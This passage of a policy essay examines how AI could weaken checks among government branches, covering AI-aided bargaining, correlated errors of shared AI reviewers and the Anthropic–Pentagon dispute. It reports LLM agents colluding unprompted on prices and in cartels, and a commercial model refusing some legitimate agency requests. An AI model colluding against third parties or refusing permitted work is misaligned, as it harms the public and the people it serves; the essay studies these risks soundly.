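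These incidents come from a classroom, so they show that such failures can happen, but not how often. When an agent sells its vote, the victim may be the person it represents, whereas collusion among officials is usually thought to come at the expense of outsiders. Agents may also collude unprompted, as bidding agents did in *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* when they used a chat channel to form cartels. Free Systems' *Things Are Getting Stranger* raises one safeguard, which is to use cryptography to lock agents into private deliberation before they vote.

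Easy communication among agents does not guarantee agreement either. P2P Foundation's *AI and the Cost of Democratic Coordination* quotes the writer Timour Kosters on a Free Systems legislature that bargained over scarce resources and produced a 10,000-word constitution but almost no policy.

None of these experiments had officials bargaining over public power. The uses of AI in Congress described earlier, such as drafting amendments and preparing questions, do not include negotiation, and Forethought expects governments and diplomats to adopt negotiation tools later than businesses. The case that AI will help rivals collude therefore rests on reasoning about bargaining costs and on games with small stakes.

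### The hope that everyone could bargain

Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, thinks easier bargaining would most help people who are now left out. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, he imagines everyone having an AI agent that knows their preferences and negotiates for them. Today a factory can pollute a poor neighborhood because the residents can't easily find one another, agree on demands and hire a lawyer. Agents for 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost at once and name a collective price for accepting the pollution. A billionaire who wanted to close a public beach for a party would have to make an open offer to everyone who would lose access.

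Krier also considers people who would exploit such a system, such as a homeowner who might demand an absurd sum to accept a new building next door. He suggests that neighbors form a club in which each privately states the least they would accept, and software combines the answers into one offer. Everyone is paid at a common rate, so exaggerating risks preventing the deal without raising one's own payment. He thinks governments could pay for basic AI agents for poor people, as they do for public defenders.

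This proposal has some force because few people take part in public decisions now. Kosters cites figures showing that only 9 percent of Americans attended a public meeting about a local issue in the year to September 2023. In 97 Massachusetts cities and towns, the people who spoke at planning and zoning meetings were more likely than other residents to be older, male and homeowners. Kosters also cites the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that writes statements meant to express what a group agrees on. In a study of 5,734 people, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators. Agreeing on a statement is much easier than agreeing on who pays, but the result suggests that people will accept an AI system as a go-between.

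Easier bargaining could also end some deadlocks that serve nobody. The House and Senate took an extra year to settle the impoundment bill, and a good mediator might have found their compromise in 1973, while Nixon was still holding back money. Shutdowns waste more, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the five-week partial shutdown of 2018 and 2019 permanently cost the economy about $3 billion.

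### A deal worth 20 that costs 30

Whether easier bargaining helps the public depends on who takes part. Suppose a president and a governor can agree on a waiver that is worth 10 to each of them but harms the public by 30, because it removes protections that Congress wrote for patients. Finding, drafting and policing the deal would take each official effort worth 12, so neither will bother. If AI cuts that effort to 2, each gains 8 and they make the deal, even though their combined gain of 16 is smaller than the public's loss.

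Suppose somebody represents the patients in the negotiation. The result depends on what Krier calls the default position, meaning who holds the right before bargaining starts. If the officials are free to go ahead, the patients must pay them more than 16 to stop. A payment of 18 would save the patients 12, but it would also reward the officials for making the threat and encourage them to think of more. If the officials need the patients' consent, they must offer at least 30. They have only 16 to offer, so the deal fails.

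| | Is there a deal? | Officials together | Public | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining costs 12 each | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Costs 2 each, public absent | Yes | +16 | −30 | −14 |
| Costs 2 each, public pays 18 to stop the deal | No | +18 | −18 | 0 |
| Costs 2 each, public's consent required | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A consent rule would still allow deals that benefit everyone. If the waiver cost patients only 12, the officials could pay them 13 and keep 3.

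In the table, the public is one person with no bargaining costs. Suppose instead that each unit is $1 million and that three million patients each lose $10. Hardly anyone would give up an evening to save $10. If an AI agent could read the waiver and register an objection for 50 cents, the patients would together spend $1.5 million to protect $30 million. Agents help less where the patients have to pay to stop the deal, because each patient can refuse to contribute and hope that others will.

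Someone must also negotiate for the patients. If one delegate can sign for all of them, the two officials can give her 6 of their 16, keep 5 each, and go ahead with the deal. This is the old problem of paying off the supervisor, so the patients would need many delegates or the power to reject what a delegate signs.

Krier leaves the default position to existing law and democratic politics, and accepts that these are slow and open to capture. That matters here because elected officials write the law that would decide whether patients must consent. In reply to Daron Acemoglu's point that nobody can hold a ruler to a promise, he argues that open bargaining would make it harder to steal what everyone can see has a price, and that governments should automate audits and the monitoring of corruption. Both measures help against officials who act in the open. They would help less against secret deals,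 because the officials with most to hide would have a say in whether to adopt the automated audits.

Forethought's plan for public oversight is meant to avoid that obstacle. An AI system would compare an institution's internal records with its public claims and pass on only the discrepancies, so outsiders would not see confidential material. Because new access to records may require legislation, Forethought suggests starting with bodies that already have access. An inspector general could use AI to check whether an agency had good reasons for withholding documents from the public. This needs no new law, but a president can still fire inspectors general, as Donald Trump did in 2025.

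### Limits that cheap bargaining does not remove

Public votes restrict bargains that need new laws. Leaders could use AI to find terms that win a majority in both chambers, but they could not hide the text or, if a fifth of the members present asked for a recorded vote, the names of those who voted for it. A public record also helps the parties to a bargain, since it proves that a member voted as she promised. American states adopted the secret ballot for ordinary voters around 1890 partly to deny vote buyers that proof. Legislators can't have the same protection, because their constituents need to know how they voted. Public votes don't restrict bargains to leave something undone, such as a chair's agreement never to call a hearing, because those bargains require no vote.

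Elections break up pacts by removing the people who made them, and no AI system can make a successor keep a predecessor's secret promise. But AI could help pacts survive frequent turnover by making monitoring cheaper. In the earlier example of two officials who ignore each other's misconduct, exposure was worth 25 and silence only about 20 when turnover was high. Suppose a monitoring system detected that one of them was preparing an exposure and alerted the other, who published his own version first. If that cut the value of the exposure to 15, both would keep quiet.

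Unequal agents are a more serious weakness in the hopeful case. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which a sophisticated corporate agent consistently beat a weaker consumer agent. In its marketplace, Anthropic secretly gave some employees its strongest model at the time and others a smaller one, and measured a difference in their results. The number of agents matters too. Sharp and colleagues warn that rich groups could flood a public consultation with submissions, though cheap agents could also help activists draft proposals and run campaigns.

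CT-Bench gives mixed evidence about this weakness. On boards where only one player needed help, automatic contracts to share chips raised the weaker player's average score by 68 percent and did not significantly change the stronger player's. When contracts let players transfer points instead, on 39 percent of such boards only one player received points, and a stronger player who said "take it or leave it" came out 7.4 points ahead on average. Both players ran on the same model, so the stronger player's advantage came from its position on the board. Even if patients had as good an agent as the president's, he would still have the power to grant the waiver.

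Sometimes agreement fails because of incentives, even when negotiating is easy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, show this for companies that replace workers with AI. Each firm saves money on every job it automates, but the workers who lose their jobs then spend less, and all the firms share that loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten firms can each save 6 by automating, and that each firm's automation destroys 10 of demand, spread evenly over all ten. A firm that automates saves 6 and bears only 1 of the loss it causes, so automating leaves it 5 better off whatever the others do. If all ten automate, each saves 6 but loses 10, and ends up 4 worse off than if none had.

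The firms would all gain from a pact not to automate, and an AI mediator could write one in seconds, but each firm would then gain 5 by breaking it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that punishment is difficult because rivals cannot see how much a firm automates and firms cannot easily undo automation. They conclude that the obstacle is incentives, not transaction costs, and recommend a tax on automation, which a government can enforce without anyone's agreement.

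The parties' fight over congressional districts has the same structure. Each party gains by redrawing the maps in the states it governs, whether or not the other does, and voters lose competitive seats. AI could draft a national truce, but a federal law or a court would have to hold the states to it. AI could sometimes change the incentives, however. If an AI auditor let firms or states see what others were doing, each could promise to cooperate as long as the others did, which they cannot do while cheating stays hidden. Such auditing would strengthen harmful pacts, since hidden cheating breaks those up too.

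### Evidence that would settle the question

An experiment could test the main fear fairly cheaply. Researchers could take a game like CT-Bench and add a third player who takes no part in the negotiation but loses from certain deals between the other two. Some pairs would bargain unaided, and others would have a confidential mediator and an AI monitor. If the tools added more harmful deals than beneficial ones, that would support the fear. In a further round, the third player would get an agent, first with only the power to make offers and then with the right to refuse. The players should include people with experience in politics, because models trained to be agreeable may trade more readily, or more honestly, than a whip or a governor's chief of staff.

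Krier's hope needs to be tested outside the laboratory. A state could offer residents free AI agents for zoning or utility decisions in towns chosen at random, and researchers could compare those towns with others to see who took part and whether the decisions changed. More comments alone would not be enough, since an agency can ignore them however many it receives. Stronger evidence would be that renters, or other people who rarely attend meetings, got better terms in the towns with agents.

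Federal waivers are a good way to study how AI affects deals among officials, because the agreements are public even when the negotiations aren't. If agencies and governors begin to use AI to negotiate waivers, researchers could compare waivers from before and after for how quickly the parties agreed, how often they gave up protections that Congress had written, and whether the affected patients had any say. Faster agreement with the protections intact would mean that AI had mostly removed waste. If the parties gave up protections more often where patients had no representative than where they had one, that would mean the difficulty of bargaining had been protecting those patients.

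## Would branches that use the same AI systems still check one another?

A bargain needs at least two willing officials, but bodies that should check one another could stop doing so unintentionally if they relied on the same AI model, vendor or platform. They might all miss an abuse that the shared system overlooked. Whoever controls the system might favor one body or cut another off. AI agents that deal with each other every day might also settle into habits that suit both sides and harm everyone else.

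### Who buys what

In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, made agreements with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that offered their AI products for a dollar or less per agency. Anthropic's agreement covered Congress and the courts as well as the executive branch, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon had signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with the same three companies and Elon Musk's xAI.

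Congress approves AI products through its own administrators. The House has offered Microsoft's Copilot to its offices, and in March 2026 the Senate cleared Copilot, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for official work. Microsoft built Copilot mainly on OpenAI's models, so an aide who checks ChatGPT's answer against Copilot's may be asking nearly the same system twice.

The federal courts do not share a single AI product, and interim guidance from July 2025 lets each court set its own policy. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that any judge can consult a chatbot while drafting an opinion and may have no duty to disclose it. In 2024, Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, disclosed that he had asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google what a disputed phrase ordinarily means and compared their answers. Schneier and Sanders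 are comfortable with judges choosing their own tools, but they worry about one company's product spreading through the judiciary.

States also buy their own AI systems. Maryland announced a partnership with Anthropic in 2025, and Massachusetts began giving ChatGPT to its executive branch employees in early 2026. Both states regularly sue the Trump administration, whose agencies have used the same products. In many cases, a few companies therefore supply both the office doing the checking and the office being checked, though often under separate contracts.

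### When two reviewers miss the same abuses

Suppose an agency's internal reviewer misses 20 percent of abuses, and an outside auditor who examines the same files also misses 20 percent. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss an abuse only 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If they tend to miss the same things, which statisticians call correlated error, the figure is higher:

P(both miss) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

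Here *p* is the share of abuses each reviewer misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The first term is the chance that both miss by coincidence. The second is the extra chance from their shared weaknesses. With *p* at 0.2 and ρ at 0.6, the total is 0.04 + 0.096, or 13.6 percent.

| Correlation between misses | Abuses both reviewers miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
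|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 8.8% | 56% |
| 0.6 | 13.6% | 32% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

A less accurate reviewer can therefore be more useful than a more accurate one. If an agency's AI system misses 20 percent of abuses and a human auditor misses half, but their mistakes are unrelated, the two together miss 10 percent. If Congress replaces the auditor with a second AI system that also misses 20 percent, and the two systems' misses have a correlation of 0.6, together they miss 13.6 percent. Keeping the human as well would cut that to 6.8 percent, provided that the human's mistakes are unrelated to both systems'.

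The best measurements of how often models err alike come from test questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with three wrong answers, chance alone would produce agreement a third of the time. The 60 percent figure is not the correlation in the formula, because it measures only how often models made the same mistake when both were wrong. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them, so using a second vendor may not provide an independent check.

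Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. When they had models grade other models' answers, the graders gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. If that carries over to government, an auditor's AI system may be too generous to a memo that a similar system drafted for the agency.

These studies used standard test questions with known answers, and an abuse in a spending record may be easier or harder to catch. They also used older models, which make more mistakes than the best models of late 2026. Two reviewers that each miss 5 percent of abuses, with a correlation of 0.8 between their misses, together miss about 4 percent. Two unrelated reviewers that each miss 20 percent do equally well. More capable models can therefore make up for their similarity, although the second reviewer in the stronger pair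 catches only about a fifth of what the first missed.

The formula also assumes that nobody is trying to fool the reviewers. An official who wants to hide an abuse could describe it in ten different ways. Suppose the auditor's model overlooks each version 20 percent of the time, independently of the others. If the official has the same model, he can test all ten versions before submitting one, and the chance that at least one gets past it is 89 percent. If the auditor uses a different model that the official can't consult, and its errors are unrelated to those of his own model, his chance stays at 20 percent. The auditor can avoid this problem by relying on evidence that the agency cannot rewrite, such as bank records and interviews.

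### Instructions and logs

An AI system's behavior depends partly on standing instructions that its users may never see. Schneier and Sanders warn that legislators will give away their power if their offices use AI mainly to turn the wishes of party leaders or interest groups into bills. Party leaders would have an easier time getting the bills they want if they also wrote the instructions for every member's AI assistant. In France, the government produced a model to help parliament consider amendments, so the executive controls a tool that legislators use to examine its bills.

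Access to an AI system's logs is a second source of control. A record of a committee's questions could show which witnesses it trusts and what it has not yet found out. The executive has obtained legislators' records from companies before. In 2017 and 2018 the Justice Department, searching for the source of leaks, obtained communications records of two Democratic members of the House and dozens of congressional aides. In 2023 a special counsel investigating Donald Trump obtained phone records of several Republican senators. The public learned of both cases years later. A committee that uses a commercial chatbot would leave a much fuller record with a company, including its unfinished thoughts.

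Control of access can matter most, because a body that loses its AI system in the middle of an inquiry also loses any work it had built around that system. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the main test so far of who can withhold an AI system from whom.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and kills people without a human decision. These limits were only contractual. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked the model and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

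In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous killing reliably, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

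Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep out suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

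Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others that depended on it. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. GSA suspended Claude on its platform for other agencies. The Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and several others began cutting it off within days. On March 3 Hegseth signed formal designations under two different statutes. The next morning the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Amodei emailed him that they were "very close" to a deal.

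The government had a serious argument that training limits into a model might leave the military with a tool that fails in battle, and that voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made this case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, arguing that the military faces too much uncertainty when a vendor it depends on reserves control over lawful uses. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. But it does not explain why the Treasury should stop using Claude, or why a defense contractor should not use it for unrelated work.

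Anthropic sued on March 9 in two courts, one for each statute. In California, Judge Rita Lin, a Biden appointee, blocked the government's measures on March 26. On August 27 she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. By then the government had backed away from its claim that the company could secretly access models it had already delivered. The statute before her applied to sabotage by an "adversary", and she found no evidence that Anthropic was one. She rejected a separate claim that the president's order violated the separation of powers. MeriTalk reported that her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor by lawful means.

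The other case went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court declined to suspend the designation, citing the risk of judges managing military technology during a war, and on September 25 it upheld the designation by 2 to 1, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The statute in this case covers manipulation of a product by "any person". Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that training Claude to decline certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the company's motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority also relied on the possibility that Anthropic could supply altered updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

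Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covers a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a republished news report. Trump appointed both judges in the majority, and George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson.

Both rulings stand for now. The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld still restricts Claude in the defense contracts it covers, while a permanent injunction blocks the other designation, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed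 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018.

### What the dispute means for the other branches

Trump's order applied to agencies, so it did not require legislators or judges to stop using Claude. But GSA, an executive agency that publicly sided with the president on the day of his order, had negotiated the agreement that offered Claude to Congress and the courts. When one branch negotiates a contract for all three, it gains a way to interrupt the others' service.

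Separate contracts would not remove the pressure on the supplier. Anthropic feared that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, mostly from customers who had no dispute with it. Any company facing such a threat has reason to avoid offending the president in all its products, including those a committee might use to investigate him. Lin's ruling protects companies that speak out, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling, if it stands, lets the Pentagon exclude a company for restrictions it builds into its models. That makes suppliers less able to take the place of the civil servants who used to refuse unlawful orders.

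The executive also needs these companies, which limits how hard it can press them. In April 2026, while the administration was defending the ban in court, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, then its newest model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun to use Mythos.

### Cooperation that nobody arranged

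AI agents may also learn to go easy on one another without any agreement, which economists call tacit collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this with agents that set prices for competing sellers and ran on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available language model. In each round an agent chose a price and saw its own sales and profit, but was not told how demand worked. The researchers made some agents patient, by telling them to maximize long-term profit, and others impatient. Some could see more of their rivals' past prices than others.

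An agent that cooperates earns a moderate profit, *C*, in every round. One that undercuts its partner earns a large profit, *D*, once, and then both compete and earn a small profit, *N*, in each later round. Cooperating is worthwhile only if the weight an agent puts on the next round, δ, is at least (*D* − *C*)/(*D* − *N*). By the same formula, the two officials in the earlier example, who could gain 10 a year from silence or 25 once from exposure, stay silent only if their arrangement has at least a 60 percent chance each year of continuing. Both sides must meet this condition, so one impatient partner is enough to spoil the arrangement.

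The agents mostly behaved as this reasoning predicts:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two impatient agents | About 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| One with more data on past prices, one with less | 7% |
| A patient agent and a simple learning program | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the model, both patient | 21% |
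| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The simple learning program used Q-learning, a method that improves by trial and error. Keppo and colleagues think it could not interpret the language model's signals of cooperation. The lower figure comes from runs in which they froze what the program had learned, and the higher one from runs in which it kept learning. Pairing language models of different sizes had little effect, because the larger one led and the smaller one followed. Adding competitors eventually broke up the collusion, but three agents charged more than two.

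These are pricing games, and nobody has shown that AI systems working for a government would do the same. The agents earned profits from high prices, whereas a chatbot that drafts questions for a hearing gains nothing when an agency stays silent. The risk would be more realistic if agents dealt with each other hundreds of times on behalf of their branches. Suppose a committee's agent requests documents from an agency's agent, and both are told to avoid delays and disputes. The committee's agent might learn to make narrow requests, and the agency's agent to answer those quickly. The process would look smooth to both branches, but the committee would no longer be asking for what it most needed.

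In the game, unequal data made it harder for sellers to collude. That result does not justify keeping records from Congress, because a committee that cannot see what an agency does cannot check it.

### One model for opposing sides

Opposing lawyers search the same legal databases and still argue against each other, and a language model can likewise write a brief for either side. The pricing game supports this comparison, since two copies of the same model cooperated or competed depending on what they were instructed to value. Keppo and colleagues also found that a different model, GPT-5-mini, responded to explicit instructions to avoid colluding. An auditor who tells a system to look for what an agency left out may get real opposition, even if the agency used the same system to write its report.

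This helps most when somebody knows what to ask for, because both sides will miss a question that neither they nor the model raises. Users also cannot always override a model's training with instructions. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, until Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An overseer using the same version to review that work could have met the same refusals.

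Sharing an AI system may also narrow the executive's lead over Congress. Agencies had a version of Claude made for national security work, and some received Mythos early. Congress would probably fall further behind if it had to build its own models to stay independent. Adding a second reviewer cuts missed abuses from 20 percent to 13.6 percent even if its misses have a correlation of 0.6 with the first reviewer's, so a shared system is an improvement for a committee with no reviewer. Sharing becomes dangerous when the system replaces auditors, inspectors and clerks who made different mistakes.

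### Separate contracts, several vendors and protected logs

Congress and the courts could buy AI under their own contracts, which would stop an executive agency from ending their service. They would be better protected if they also kept a copy of the model on computers they control. Lin found that Anthropic could not see, change or shut down a model once it had been delivered to the Pentagon. A committee with its own copy could keep working if its supplier quarreled with Congress or gave in to the president, though the supplier could still withhold newer versions. Congress would have to pay for the computers and for people to run them, and an old copy would gradually fall behind the agencies' models.

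Buying from several vendors protects well against a cut-off but less well against shared mistakes, because the best models make similar errors. It also doesn't guarantee a range of policies, since the vendors' terms will tend to converge if all of them must accept any lawful use to sell to the Pentagon. To get a different view, an overseer probably needs a different kind of reviewer, such as a statistical program that flags odd payments or a person who visits the site. The simple learning program disrupted collusion in the pricing game for a similar reason, though a result from a game is only suggestive.

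Congress could require AI companies to notify a chamber before giving its members' AI records to the executive, with an exception a judge could approve when a member is the suspect. Outsiders also have difficulty getting logs from the executive's own systems. The Pentagon's version of Claude records a risk score for each request, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. A law could require that copies of such records go to a store controlled by the courts, to be opened on a showing of likely abuse. Presidents would object that this exposes military secrets and private deliberations, and judges would have to weigh those claims case by case. The store would still make it harder to destroy evidence before anyone asked for it.

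### Evidence that would settle the question

Researchers could measure correlated error directly by planting abuses in realistic but invented agency records. Four reviewers would check the records: one using the same model as the agency, one using a different company's model, one using a statistical program, and a human auditor. Researchers would then report the share of abuses that both reviewers in each pair miss, since they can learn little about the value of a second reviewer from each one's accuracy alone. The Congressional Research Service plans to compare five commercial products in fiscal 2027, and could learn something similar at almost no extra cost by recording which errors the products share.

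A document-request game would test tacit coordination better than a pricing game does. One agent would act for a committee and another for an agency with something to hide, over hundreds of requests. If pairs running on the same model uncovered less than pairs on different models, even when instructed to be adversarial, branches would have good reason to insist on different systems for such work. If the instructions removed the difference, the branches could share a vendor and concentrate on who writes the instructions.

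The Anthropic case will provide evidence about control. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, other suppliers then drop limits they had kept, and the president's critics in Congress find their tools becoming more cautious about him, pressure on the vendor will have affected the other branches. If suppliers keep selling Congress tools that work as well against the president as for him, even after seeing what the Pentagon can do to a company, sharing vendors will look less dangerous.
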